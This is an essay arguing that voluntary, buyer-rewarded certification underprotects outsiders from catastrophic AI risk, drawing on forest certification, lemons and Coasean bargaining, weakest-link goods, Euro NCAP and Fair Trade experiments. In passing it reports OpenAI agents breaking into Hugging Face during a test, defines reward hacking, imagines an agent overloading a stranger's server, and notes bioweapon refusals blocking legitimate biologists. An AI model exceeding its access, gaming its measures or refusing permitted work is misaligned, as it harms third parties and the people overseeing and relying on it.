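# Why market-driven certification struggles to protect outsiders from catastrophic AI risks

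## How private certification works and who rewards it

Private certification is a non-state body's written confirmation that a firm, product or process meets a stated standard. Shoppers see it as a label on coffee or fish, and companies can now get certificates for how they manage AI. Some laws require firms to hold a certificate, but in market-driven certification firms seek one voluntarily because buyers, retailers or investors reward it. Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, date the first global scheme of this kind to 1993, in forestry, and list coffee, fisheries, ecotourism, organic food and aquarium species among the fields that followed.

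Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could be certified in the same way. An independent auditor could check a developer against a safety standard, and customers could prefer developers that pass. But such a scheme might not protect outsiders, because customers have good reason to reward a product that works well for them and much weaker reason to reward one that avoids harming other people. How serious this problem is depends on what pushes companies to get certified, and forestry has the longest record to learn from.

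### From standard to reward

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an international membership body, writes standards for sustainable forestry but does not issue certificates. FSC's *Certification system* explains that separate organisations called certification bodies do the auditing. They inspect forests and the mills and traders that handle the wood afterwards, so that a certified plank can be traced back to a certified forest (the "chain of custody"). A technical expert who took no part in the audit reviews it before the certification body decides whether to grant a certificate. A firm that passes signs a licence agreement and may then put the FSC logo on its products. The certification body continues to audit the firm and can suspend or end its certificate.

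The accreditor, Assurance Services International (ASI), assesses certification bodies every year and can suspend them. But because its contracts are only with those bodies, ASI cannot withdraw a forest's certificate when it finds a fault there. It has to report the fault and make sure the certification body acts.

The firm being inspected pays most of the cost of certification. Bureau Veritas, a certification body, says in *FSC certification documents and standards* that its funding comes from client payments, which cover auditors' days, travel, administrative and technical costs, and FSC's own fees. Certification bodies owe FSC an annual charge by contract, under its *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* policy, and they pass this charge on to their clients. In its *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* notice (2025), FSC announced a 5.7% increase from January 2026 and asked certification bodies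 to inform their clients and adjust their prices. For accreditation costs, FSC refers certification bodies to ASI's fee schedule. FSC also pays ASI for services it receives as a client, but it has no say in what auditors charge.

An auditor that depends on fees from the firms it audits has a conflict of interest. More fundamentally, a firm will pay for certification only if it expects something in return. Certification itself gives the firm only a logo, so the return has to come from customers who pay more, retailers who would otherwise buy elsewhere, investors, or critics who stop criticizing it.

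### What a certificate does for a buyer

Economists usually explain customers' interest in certification by information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot see. The classic treatment is George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars.

In a version of his model with dollar figures, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars below $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the better cars leave the market and the average car is worth only about $563 to a buyer. At any price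 *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is always less than *p*, so nobody trades.

If a mechanic whom buyers trust certifies a car that its owner values at $1,600, a buyer will pay up to $2,400. The sale then creates $800 of gain to share, and the owner will gladly give the mechanic some of it. Certification pays for itself without a legal requirement because the buyer will enjoy the quality it reveals.

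Suppose the mechanic instead certifies that the exhaust does little harm to people who live along the road. The buyer may be glad to know this, but the car drives the same. Harm from the exhaust is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. Better information lets buyers take an externality into account, but it doesn't give them a selfish reason to do so.

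Poor forestry mostly harms people other than the timber's buyer, because a board from a badly run forest saws and nails like any other. Forest certification therefore needed another reason for buyers to care, and campaigners gave them one.

### How retailers came to ask for certified wood

Governments failed to agree on a global forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* (Lawson and Cashore, 2003) describes how, by 1993, environmental groups, retailers and other social organisations had set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and were trying to use the market to impose the rules that states had not. To keep any one interest from dominating, FSC split the votes at its international level equally among environmental, social and economic chambers, and divided each chamber equally between developed and developing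 countries. Campaigners had already run timber boycotts, and FSC allowed them to also offer firms a reward for complying.

The largest target was Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain that sold close to 10% of the world's lumber, according to BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999). The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of campaign histories at Swarthmore College, describes how the Rainforest Action Network and its allies campaigned against the company's sale of wood from old-growth forests. On 14 October 1998 they demonstrated at 75 of its 713 stores. Some protesters locked themselves to the merchandise; others gave shoppers "rain forest tours" of the aisles and took over a store's intercom to announce where the old-growth products were. Investors also put pressure on the company. Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy*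 (2004) describes a shareholder resolution that Trillium filed with the As You Sow Foundation, which came before the annual meeting in 1999.

Three months after that meeting, the chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised that by the end of 2002 the stores would stop selling wood from "endangered areas" and give preference to certified wood. He did not name FSC, though BuildingGreen quoted the president of an industry body who thought only FSC fitted the description. According to the database, the pledge pushed rival chains such as Lowe's and Menards in the same direction. That is plausible, but the database entry does not include a measure of how far they moved.

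Home Depot's explanation for using FSC certification has much in common with Akerlof's account of buyers who cannot observe the quality of what they buy. In *Certified*, a trade-magazine column, Jarvis, the manager responsible for the company's environmental purchasing, wrote that Home Depot could not inspect forests around the world itself and so relied on FSC. The company did lack this information, but it wanted it largely because of the threat of more protests in its stores.

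Producers mostly gained access to buyers. Jarvis reported that the chain was selling high-volume certified items at the same price as uncertified competitors, and hinted that suppliers who certified were winning business from those who waited. Melton's *Home Depot Switches 40 Stores to FSC Lumber* reports that years later, when Home Depot switched framing lumber in 40 San Francisco Bay Area stores to FSC wood, it again promised no extra cost to shoppers. Neither case gave producers much reason to expect a price premium.

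JD Irving, a family-owned Canadian company that managed over 2 million hectares of woodland, had mixed motives for seeking certification. Lawson and Cashore found that it wanted to lead in a distinct market for certified wood, with Home Depot as an influential client. It also wanted to answer critics of its clearcutting and pesticide use, and the strict standard backed by most environmental groups was the best available way to do so. It had land certified in New Brunswick in 1998 and in Maine in 2000.

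Home Depot's side of the bargain is less clear. NRDC, an American environmental group, later complained that the company still used its 1999 wording without defining "endangered", and that it lacked a commitment to FSC. Sustainability Magazine's *How The Home Depot Became a Leader in Sustainable Forestry* reports that since 2018 the company has required FSC certification for wood from the Amazon and Congo basins, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. Both can be true if NRDC meant a commitment covering all the company's wood. Either way, if the reward for certification depends on one retailer's policy, any weakness in the policy also weakens the reward.

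### Cashore's theory of authority from markets

Benjamin Cashore, a political scientist, made forestry the test case for a general theory of such schemes. Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, called them "non-state market-driven" governance. Their rules get authority from producers and buyers along the supply chain, who decide whether to take part, and the state does not use its sovereign power to make anyone comply. Cashore drew on organisational sociology to explain when these producers and buyers would accept a private body as entitled to govern them. Their support may be pragmatic (taking part serves their interests), moral (it seems right) or cognitive (they have stopped imagining an alternative).

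In Levin and colleagues' version of the theory, someone must verify compliance with a certification scheme, and the scheme must have standing procedures through which a wide range of interested parties can revise its rules, so a company's pledge about its own conduct does not qualify.

*Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) divides the growth of a certification scheme into phases, which Levin and colleagues summarise. The early members are firms that already meet much of the standard, or that activists have shamed or boycotted. Demand is too weak to bring in the rest, whose compliance costs are probably higher. Without price premiums, those firms will join only if the scheme relaxes its standard. If it refuses, it stays in a niche, and the industry may set up a rival. A scheme reaches full political legitimacy only when business, social and environmental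 groups all treat it as the proper place to settle their disputes.

American forest companies set up a rival to the FSC, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, through their trade association. According to Lawson and Cashore, the competition led the FSC to make some principles more acceptable to industry and led the industry scheme to tighten loose rules. Competition between certification schemes therefore does not have to become a race to weaker standards.

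Cashore applied the theory in a summary for general readers, Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets*. He argues that the best producers need early rewards, and that standards must be strict enough to be meaningful without putting the first members at a serious disadvantage. Supply and demand must also grow together, each encouraging the other. He also warns that having many competing labels confuses consumers.

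JD Irving's later conduct shows how easily this balance fails. The company kept supporting FSC in the north-eastern United States but withdrew its support in the Canadian Maritimes. Lawson and Cashore attribute the withdrawal to the company's feeling that it had been shut out of writing the regional rules. Cashore's summary attributes it to standards much tougher than the law required. Both explanations may be true, and either way the company was free to leave. An AI developer that disliked a market-driven safety standard would have the same freedom.

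### Whom an AI system can harm

AI systems can harm users, business customers and outsiders. A user might ask a chatbot about his medicines, take the wrong dose and fall ill. A business customer, such as a shop, might pay for an AI agent to keep its accounts, and the agent might delete them. A criminal might use an AI model to help make a dangerous virus that makes people ill in a country where the developer sells nothing. Those people are outsiders, which here means anyone who may be harmed by an AI system but has no contract with its developer or user.

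The user and the shop are roughly like Akerlof's car buyer. They want to know whether the product is safe for them, and they can take their money elsewhere if it is not. The people with the virus had no money in the transaction, so their illness is an externality.

A catastrophic risk is a small chance of harm so large that it could exceed what the responsible firm and its insurers can pay. Harm to outsiders is often much smaller. For example, if a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, its operator can probably afford the damages. A catastrophe would harm customers too, but most of its victims would be outsiders because most people in its path would have no dealings with the firm.

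### What earlier schemes suggest for AI standards

Graeme Auld, who has worked with Cashore on forest certification, applied the history of private governance to AI in *Governing AI through ethical standards* (Auld, Casovan and colleagues, 2022). The paper distinguishes three pathways by what companies and civil-society groups want from the state. *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022) sets out the motives behind each pathway.

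On the "oppose and fend off" pathway, private standards serve to keep government out. Companies keep their autonomy and lower the risk of a scandal, while campaigners can press companies directly without waiting for slow official processes. On the "engage and push" pathway, both groups feed their standards into government rule-making, because governments are better placed to provide stability and hold competitors to the same rules. On the "lead and inspire" pathway, private schemes show what is possible and give the state a blueprint. Cashore's summary gives the example of green building councils, whose models were incorporated into municipal building codes.

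Auld and colleagues judged that AI standards were mostly on the "engage and push" pathway. According to the Responsible AI Institute's summary of the article, they expected three sources of instability: growing demands for AI governance, conspicuous AI failures that redirect attention, and standards that fragment as particular sectors and states adapt them. Two of the four authors worked at that institute, which was developing an AI certification programme, so they had a stake in the subject. The article also concerns AI ethics broadly, and its evidence predates the present generation of models. Its distinction between pathways is still useful because private standards need customers to reward them indefinitely if they are meant to keep the law away, but not if they are on their way into law.

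Can certification protect outsiders from catastrophic AI risks if it depends on rewards from buyers, retailers or investors, and those outsiders buy nothing from the developer? If not, could insurance requirements, government purchasing rules or the fear that one developer's failure would disgrace them all give developers a reason to seek certification, or must the law create the demand?

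## The argument that the market leaves outsiders unprotected

Sceptics of market-driven certification need not suppose that developers are wicked, customers ignorant or auditors corrupt. Their argument rests on ordinary self-interest, and in its strongest form it has four premises:

1. A developer pays for a safeguard, or for a certificate that requires one, only if the extra revenue covers the cost.
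2. Customers pay extra for a safeguard only to the extent that it reduces their own losses.
3. Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders.
4. Outsiders are too many and too scattered to club together and pay the developer themselves.

Developers will therefore go without some safeguards that are worth far more than they cost. A voluntary certificate that requires those safeguards will attract few developers, however good its auditors are, because the safeguards mostly benefit people who are not customers.

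The third premise is close to what the legal scholar Gabriel Weil regards as the primary market failure in AI. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil argued that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable systems, while most of the risk falls on people who have no choice about it. His example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon. Weil was arguing for liability and did not discuss certification, but accepting his diagnosis means accepting most of the argument above.

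Scholars of accident law have long treated customers and strangers differently. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, partly because firms that fear losing sales will often make their products safer anyway. Strangers cannot put this pressure on firms because they have no purchases to withhold. The article discusses liability to strangers separately, and *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) also separates firms' liability to customers from their liability to strangers.

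### A safeguard worth having that nobody buys

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer *C* dollars a year. It is worth *B* a year to the developer's buyers and *E* a year to outsiders. The developer can recover at most *B* by charging more, so it will buy the safeguard only if

*B* ≥ *C* (the private condition).

Society as a whole gains from the safeguard if

*B* + *E* ≥ *C* (the social condition).

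The trouble lies with safeguards that meet the social condition and fail the private one.

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $200 million a year and saves buyers $50 million a year, perhaps because the product fails less often. It also cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The disaster would cost outsiders $500 billion, so the reduction is worth 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million a year.

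The safeguard therefore brings $550 million in benefits a year at a cost of $200 million, a net gain of $350 million. But the developer would collect at most $50 million of those benefits and lose at least $150 million a year, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard.

The conclusion holds even if the estimated cut in risk is three times too high, which matters because the figures are invented and nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster to a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard is worth having if outsiders gain at least $150 million from it, which means a cut of at least 0.03 percentage points. If the true cut were smaller, the developer would be right to refuse. Weil uses the same kind of calculation, counting a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe as $2 billion of expected harm. He calls the estimation problem formidable and adds that any programme for reducing AI risk has to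 rely on such an estimate, at least implicitly.

A rival of the same size could skip the safeguard and cut its prices by $200 million, and customers who value the safeguard at $50 million would take the discount. A developer therefore can't count on a safer product to win it far more than $50 million, even though customers who prefer that product would bring all their spending with them.

A developer with better motives still faces the same rival. The people who run AI companies may care about outsiders, and they would be among the victims of a large enough disaster, so the first premise is too strict as a description of how they all behave. A developer with money to spare can pay for safeguards that its customers do not reward, but its competitors avoid that cost. How long it can keep paying depends on its profits and its investors' patience. Courts could also change its incentives by making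 it pay for the harm it causes, though no firm can pay more than its assets and insurance cover.

### Why outsiders do not pay for their own protection

In the example, adopting the safeguard would cost the developer a net $150 million, and the safeguard is worth $500 million to outsiders. The outsiders could pay the developer $160 million to adopt it, and everyone would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase made this kind of bargain famous, and it is the most direct challenge to the fourth premise.

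Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 beyond his other costs. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it. Keeping the steer then means turning down $3, which costs him as much as paying $3. The law therefore changes who pays whom, but not the size of the herd.

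This works when bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase himself called very unrealistic. People making a deal have to find each other, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. One farmer and one cattle-raiser can manage this, but suppose the outsiders in the AI example are five billion people. The safeguard is worth 10 cents a year to each of them, and each person's share of the $150 million shortfall is 3 cents. Collecting that share would cost more than 3 cents, even before anyone checked whether the developer had done what it was paid to do.

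Coase thought economists tended to overrate government regulation, and he pointed out that it is expensive, open to political pressure and sometimes worse than doing nothing. But he allowed that it was particularly likely to help with a nuisance such as factory smoke, where so many people are involved that bargaining is costly. An AI catastrophe would involve many more people than factory smoke does.

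AI might itself make bargaining easier. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, describes them as poised to reduce transaction costs dramatically. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines every person having an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates with millions of others. With such agents, 10,000 residents near a factory could instantly form a coalition and name a price for its pollution.

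Even if negotiating cost little, people would still have a reason to hide what protection is worth to them. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, illustrates this with a factory and a town of *n* residents, each of whom knows privately how much the pollution bothers him. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and a fair scheme would charge the most to those who suffer most. Each resident can then save money by understating how much he suffers. By lying, he risks making the collection fall short, but that risk shrinks as the town grows, while the money he saves stays the same. In a big enough town, everybody understates how much they suffer and the collection fails.

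Giving the right to the residents creates the opposite problem. If each of them can forbid production, the factory must compensate them all, so each has a reason to exaggerate the harm they would suffer. In a large town, the demands add up to more than the factory can pay, and it never opens, even if it should.

Neeman's own conclusion is more hopeful than these two results, which he takes from earlier papers. Suppose the law lets the factory produce up to an intermediate level and lets residents block anything above it. Residents then have reasons both to overstate and to understate their harm. If the level is set well, these reasons can balance, so that a mediator can get honest answers and an efficient deal. Where such a solution exists, a range of levels will work. In other cases, an arbitrator has to use slight coercion to bring people into the agreement.

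The possibility of bargaining between outsiders and developers is a weak argument for leaving AI safety to the market. Lawmakers would have to give outsiders a right against the developer before bargaining began, and someone might have to compel people to take part.

Dixit and Olson (1997) also take up compulsion in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*. They point out that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people must first decide whether to join, and someone who stays away can enjoy the result without paying for it. In their model, an efficient outcome was possible, but even very small transaction costs prevented it. Hong and Lim (2016) then ran the game with real people. Their groups also fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly when there were more players, so people evidently free-ride less than the models predict. However,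 a laboratory group is very different from billions of strangers who have never heard of the developer and would gain a few cents each.

Krier does not think his scheme would deal with catastrophic risks. He writes that a terrorist with a pathogen is not someone to bargain with, and that preventing such attacks is the state's job. That concession is about attackers, whereas a developer is a business that someone could pay to take more care. Such a deal is blocked because only governments can make billions of people contribute, by taxing them.

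### When one careless developer is enough

The example so far has involved one developer, but there are several, and even a fairly successful certification scheme would probably sign up only some of them. Partial coverage still helps in forestry, because a certified forest is better managed whatever happens in the forest next to it. Certifying only some AI developers protects outsiders less reliably, because a catastrophe caused by an uncertified developer could reach everyone, including the customers of the certified ones.

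Suppose five careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a sixth, careless one has a 2% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody causes one is 0.999⁵ × 0.98, or about 97.51%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2.49%. If the five careful developers then join a certification scheme that halves their risk to 0.05% each, the chance of a catastrophe falls only to about 2.24%.

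| What changes | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.49% |
| The five careful developers halve their risk | 2.24% |
| The five careful developers eliminate their risk | 2.00% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 1.49% |
| The careless developer becomes as safe as the others | 0.60% |

Certifying the five would lower the annual chance of a $500 billion disaster by about 0.24 percentage points, which is worth roughly $1.2 billion a year. Getting the careless developer alone to halve its risk would be worth more, about $5 billion a year, but like the forest companies furthest from the standard, that developer is the one a voluntary scheme is least likely to recruit.

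The chances may not be independent either. Weil imagines Meta releasing a model openly and Chinese laboratories learning from it, which puts pressure on OpenAI to move faster and take less care. In such a race, a careless developer adds to the total risk both directly and by pushing more careful developers to take less care.

Economists have a name for situations that depend on the worst performer. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid for them. The usual assumption was that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out that in some cases it equals the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. A short correction, Hirshleifer (1985), gives the rule as

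*X* = min *xᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is what person *i* contributes and *X* is what everybody gets. AI risk fits this rule only loosely. Under a strict weakest-link rule the five careful developers' efforts would have changed nothing, whereas in the example they lowered the risk by about a tenth.

Hirshleifer's main result, that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary one, sounds encouraging for AI. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule.

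Suppose, for example, that ten landowners each maintain one stretch of a sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest point. Raising the whole wall by a metre would cost each owner $1,000 and save each one $1,500. An owner who leaves his stretch low can't rely on the others, because the sea would come through it and flood him too. If he expects the others to raise their stretches, he will raise his own, since he spends $1,000 to save $1,500. His incentive matches that of the whole group, which spends $10,000 to save $15,000.

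Now suppose each owner would save only $500, and the wall also protects a village whose people own no part of it and would lose a great deal in a flood. The owners leave the wall as it is, even though raising it would be well worth the money once the village's losses are counted. AI developers are in the same position. Hirshleifer's result gives them some reason to match one another in preventing harm they would suffer themselves, but no reason to prevent harm to outsiders. And if one owner lives on a hill and thinks floods are unlikely, his stretch stays low and limits everyone's protection. A developer that doubts the danger would have much the same effect.

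### Who pays for safety research

Weil separates the harm to outsiders from a second problem, which is that safety research is a public good. Any number of developers can use a new way of making AI systems safer without using it up, and it is hard to keep secret while in use. Rivals therefore share in the results of research that they did not pay for.

The two problems can occur separately. If a developer had no competitors, no rivals could copy its research, but it would still neglect outsiders. If every possible victim were a customer, competing developers would still underfund research, since each could wait for another to do it.

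Research resembles the other unusual case in Hirshleifer's article, the "best-shot" good. The amount available of such a good equals the largest single contribution, because one success serves everyone. Hirshleifer found that people neglect best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments supported this. Too few AI developers may therefore look for better safety methods, and once somebody finds one, the developer that most needs it may not use it.

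Certification is a poor remedy for the first of these. A certificate can reward developers for using a good method, but the firm that invented it and the firm that copied it would get the same certificate. Weil suggests supporting research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy, which he treats as separate from his liability proposals.

### When buyers and outsiders need the same safeguard

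The argument is weaker where a catastrophe could harm buyers as well as outsiders, or where a safeguard that buyers want for everyday reasons might also prevent a catastrophe.

The developer's customers would also be among the victims. Suppose the disaster in the example would cost them $100 billion, on top of the $500 billion it would cost outsiders. Halving its yearly chance would then be worth another $100 million to customers as a group, bringing their total gain to $150 million, which is still less than the $200 million cost.

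Even this overstates what they would pay. With a million customers, the extra protection is worth $100 a year to each. But a customer gets that protection whenever the developer adopts the safeguard, even if he paid nothing extra, and taking his business elsewhere will hardly affect the developer's decision. He is in the same position as the resident of the large town who understates his dislike of smoke. The original $50 million is different because customers benefit from a more reliable product only if they buy it. Only a customer large enough to change a developer's policy on its own would have much reason to pay for its share of the protection against catastrophe.

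The market is more likely to provide a shared safeguard. Suppose the $200 million safeguard in the first example saves buyers $250 million a year instead of $50 million. The private condition now holds, because $250 million is more than $200 million. The developer buys the safeguard to please its customers, and outsiders receive their $500 million of protection free, without anyone having to be generous or to organise them.

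However, the developer will go no further than its customers' interests justify. Suppose a stronger version would cost an extra $100 million, save buyers an extra $20 million and be worth an extra $300 million to outsiders. Society would gain $220 million overall, but the developer would turn it down because its buyers would gain less than it costs. The overlap between customers' and outsiders' interests can therefore give outsiders a good deal of protection but still less than they need.

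How well a market protects outsiders depends partly on how many of the safeguards they need are also ones that buyers want. Krier suggests that markets have good reason to solve many of the open problems in making AI agents trustworthy. One of his examples is reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure used to judge it without doing the job properly. He argues that no company or person wants such an agent.

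He is probably right about much of the work on reliability. A shop that lets an agent run its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, stay within its permissions and report its failures. An agent that does these things is also less likely to do something disastrous to a stranger. But a customer mainly cares how the agent treats him. The customer has less reason to complain if the agent finishes his work on time by overloading somebody else's server.

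The security that customers and developers want for themselves gives outsiders some protection too. Business customers want a developer to protect the data they hand over, and defences that keep thieves away from that data may also help keep them away from the model. The developer has its own reason to guard the model, which is expensive to build and valuable to competitors, but only has a commercial reason to spend as much as keeping it secret is worth to the business. If criminals or a hostile government could use a stolen model to kill large numbers of people, outsiders need stronger protection than the developer's profits would justify. Weil notes that AI companies may be unable to keep out state-backed hackers even if they want to, and thinks governments may have to help them.

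Some safeguards offer customers almost no benefit. When a developer trains its model to refuse to help make a biological weapon, it mostly protects outsiders. The refusals affect would-be attackers most, but the model may also refuse legitimate biologists. For those biologists the safeguard has negative value, so *B* could be below zero. Identity checks on customers who ask for dangerous capabilities have the same drawback.

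Delaying the release of a dangerous model protects outsiders but makes customers wait for a product they want. Containing experimental systems during training and testing is also hard to sell, because there may be no customer yet. These systems can already harm outsiders, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

Outsiders would be better protected if precautions against ordinary failures also reliably reduced catastrophic ones. Writing about liability, Weil considers the possibility that the cheapest ways to avoid harms a company can pay for might do little to prevent harms it cannot pay for. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but lists it as a way his own proposal could fail. The overlap objection has the same weakness. It seems convincing for an agent that exceeds its permissions, but much less so for a model that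 works perfectly for the person misusing it.

### Putting outsiders' safety into a rating that buyers want

A certifier might get around the problem by using one mark to cover both buyers' safety and outsiders' safety. Car-makers have already faced a similar situation, because pedestrians are outsiders to the sale of a car.

The European New Car Assessment Programme, Euro NCAP, crash-tests cars and publishes the results for shoppers. It used to give each car separate ratings for adult occupants, child occupants and pedestrians. In 2008, Euro NCAP noted that most manufacturers earned four or five stars for protecting adult occupants, while pedestrian results were generally low. It said in a statement published by The Auto Channel (2008) that no manufacturer had reached four stars for pedestrian protection and that 67% of the models tested the year before had received only two. Euro NCAP worried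 that many manufacturers were pursuing high occupant scores to attract consumers and neglecting other kinds of safety.

This is what we would expect if the second premise is true. Euro NCAP believed that car buyers also cared about the safety of other road users, but if they did, their concern had not yet done much to protect pedestrians.

Euro NCAP then replaced the separate results with one overall score of up to five stars, in which pedestrian protection was one of four parts (*New rating to play starring role in improving car safety*, 2009). A manufacturer that wanted to show customers five stars now had to give some protection to people outside the car. After the first year, Euro NCAP (2010) reported "much more focus on pedestrian protection". Euro NCAP was judging its own reform, and legislation on pedestrian safety was already on its way in 2008, so the new rating may not deserve all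 the credit. The reform is still an encouraging precedent because it used buyers' concern for themselves to push manufacturers to protect other people.

An AI certificate could work in the same way by covering reliability and catastrophic risk together. Suppose the reliability part costs a developer $60 million a year and is worth $300 million to buyers, while the original safeguard costs $200 million and is worth $50 million to them. The combined certificate costs $260 million and is worth $350 million to buyers, so a developer that can charge for the full benefit makes $90 million by getting it. Buyers' demand for reliability therefore gives the developer a reason to adopt the safeguard that protects outsiders.

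But a certificate for reliability alone would make the same developer $240 million. The $150 million difference is the safeguard's shortfall on its own. In a combined certificate, the profit from reliability covers that shortfall, but this works only as long as nobody offers developers a reliability certificate separately. Euro NCAP was well placed to prevent that. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) describes the programme as covering the majority of the most popular cars in Europe, so a manufacturer could not easily replace Euro NCAP's stars with a more convenient label. AI developers could more easily choose a narrower certificate or create their own, as American forest companies did when they set up a rival to the FSC.

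## Whether buyers and investors pay to protect other people

Some shoppers pay extra for coffee because a label promises a better deal for farmers they will never meet. The argument against market-driven certification assumes that customers pay for a safeguard only to the extent that it reduces their own losses, which does not hold in general. Whether customers would also pay AI developers to protect other people depends on what shoppers think they are buying when they pay for someone else's welfare.

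### What the optimists argue

Some optimists about markets base their case on self-interest rather than generosity. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that companies already treat AI risk as business risk. Many firms hold back from using AI because they cannot measure or control what might go wrong, so anyone who can reduce that uncertainty has something to sell. They describe four ways to reduce it: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. They also cite a projection that the business of making AI less risky will be worth $276 billion by 2030.

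This explains well why firms would pay to avoid their own losses, but not as well why they would pay to protect outsiders. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that it is unfair to reject voluntary standards for falling short of an ideal regulator, since no such regulator exists. Voluntary standards already govern much of the internet, mobile networks and encryption. They are written by experts close to the technology, can be revised quickly and can apply across borders. Mueller and Yoo concede that these standards bind nobody and that industry may capture the bodies that write them, but they believe careful design and government support can keep both problems manageable.

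However, companies have a stronger reason to follow internet standards than AI standards meant to protect other people. A phone that does not meet the wireless standard cannot connect to the network, but a model that does not meet a standard on biological weapons works just as well for nearly everyone who pays for it. Mueller and Yoo may be right that an imperfect voluntary standard would be better than an imperfect law, but a developer would still need a reason to adopt it. If its customers' self-interest is not enough, their concern for other people would have to make up the difference.

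### How much shoppers paid for Fair Trade coffee

In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, more than 75% said they would pay at least 50 cents extra per pound for Fair Trade coffee. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira cite this figure in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), but they suspect that respondents were partly trying to look good, so they studied how shoppers spent their own money.

The experiment ran in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. It used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a cheaper blend at $10.99. Customers scooped both from bins. The researchers paired similar stores and randomly chose which store in each pair would start with a Fair Trade label on the bins. The other store started with a label of the same size and colour that named only the brand. After four weeks the stores swapped labels for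 another four. Any difference in sales between the two labels was therefore unlikely to come from the kind of store, the time of year or having a label at all.

Combined sales of the two coffees rose by about 10% when the bins carried the Fair Trade label, which at that stage added nothing to the price.

In a second experiment, the stores raised both prices by a dollar and added a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by more than 30%, and its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99. Sales of the French Roast rose by 2%, though that estimate is imprecise and the data are also compatible with a fall of about 13%. Judging by the chain's past promotions, a dollar increase would normally have cut French Roast sales by about a third, so many of its buyers seem to have been willing to pay 8% more to help the farmers.

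This is good evidence that customers are not purely selfish. But their generosity can be quite limited, since many buyers of the cheaper coffee would not pay an extra dollar. Before the experiment, the chain had charged no more for its Fair Trade coffees than for similar ones, just as Home Depot promised not to charge shoppers extra for certified wood. Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3% of the American retail coffee market at the time. *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) describes a similar gap in clothing, where shoppers say they care deeply about sweatshops but the market for ethically made goods is small.

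Forest certification grew well beyond a niche, but most certified forest is in Europe and North America, where many producers already met much of the standard and sold to retailers who asked for certification. It spread less in the tropics, even though tropical forests were among the campaigners' first concerns and included some of those most in need of protection. Much tropical timber goes to local buyers who do not ask for a certificate. Farmers also clear a great deal of forest for cattle and crops, and a timber certificate offers them no reward for stopping.

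### Why an AI disaster is harder to sell against

Fair Trade coffee makes it easier for shoppers to be generous because they can picture who benefits, the extra cost is small, and each purchase does some good by itself.

The cost of AI safety might be low enough for customers to accept. The safeguard in the previous section's invented example had a shortfall of $150 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could cover that by raising prices 0.75%. French Roast drinkers accepted an increase ten times as large. Some safeguards, such as holding back a finished model for six months, cost far more, but customers would hardly notice the price of many others.

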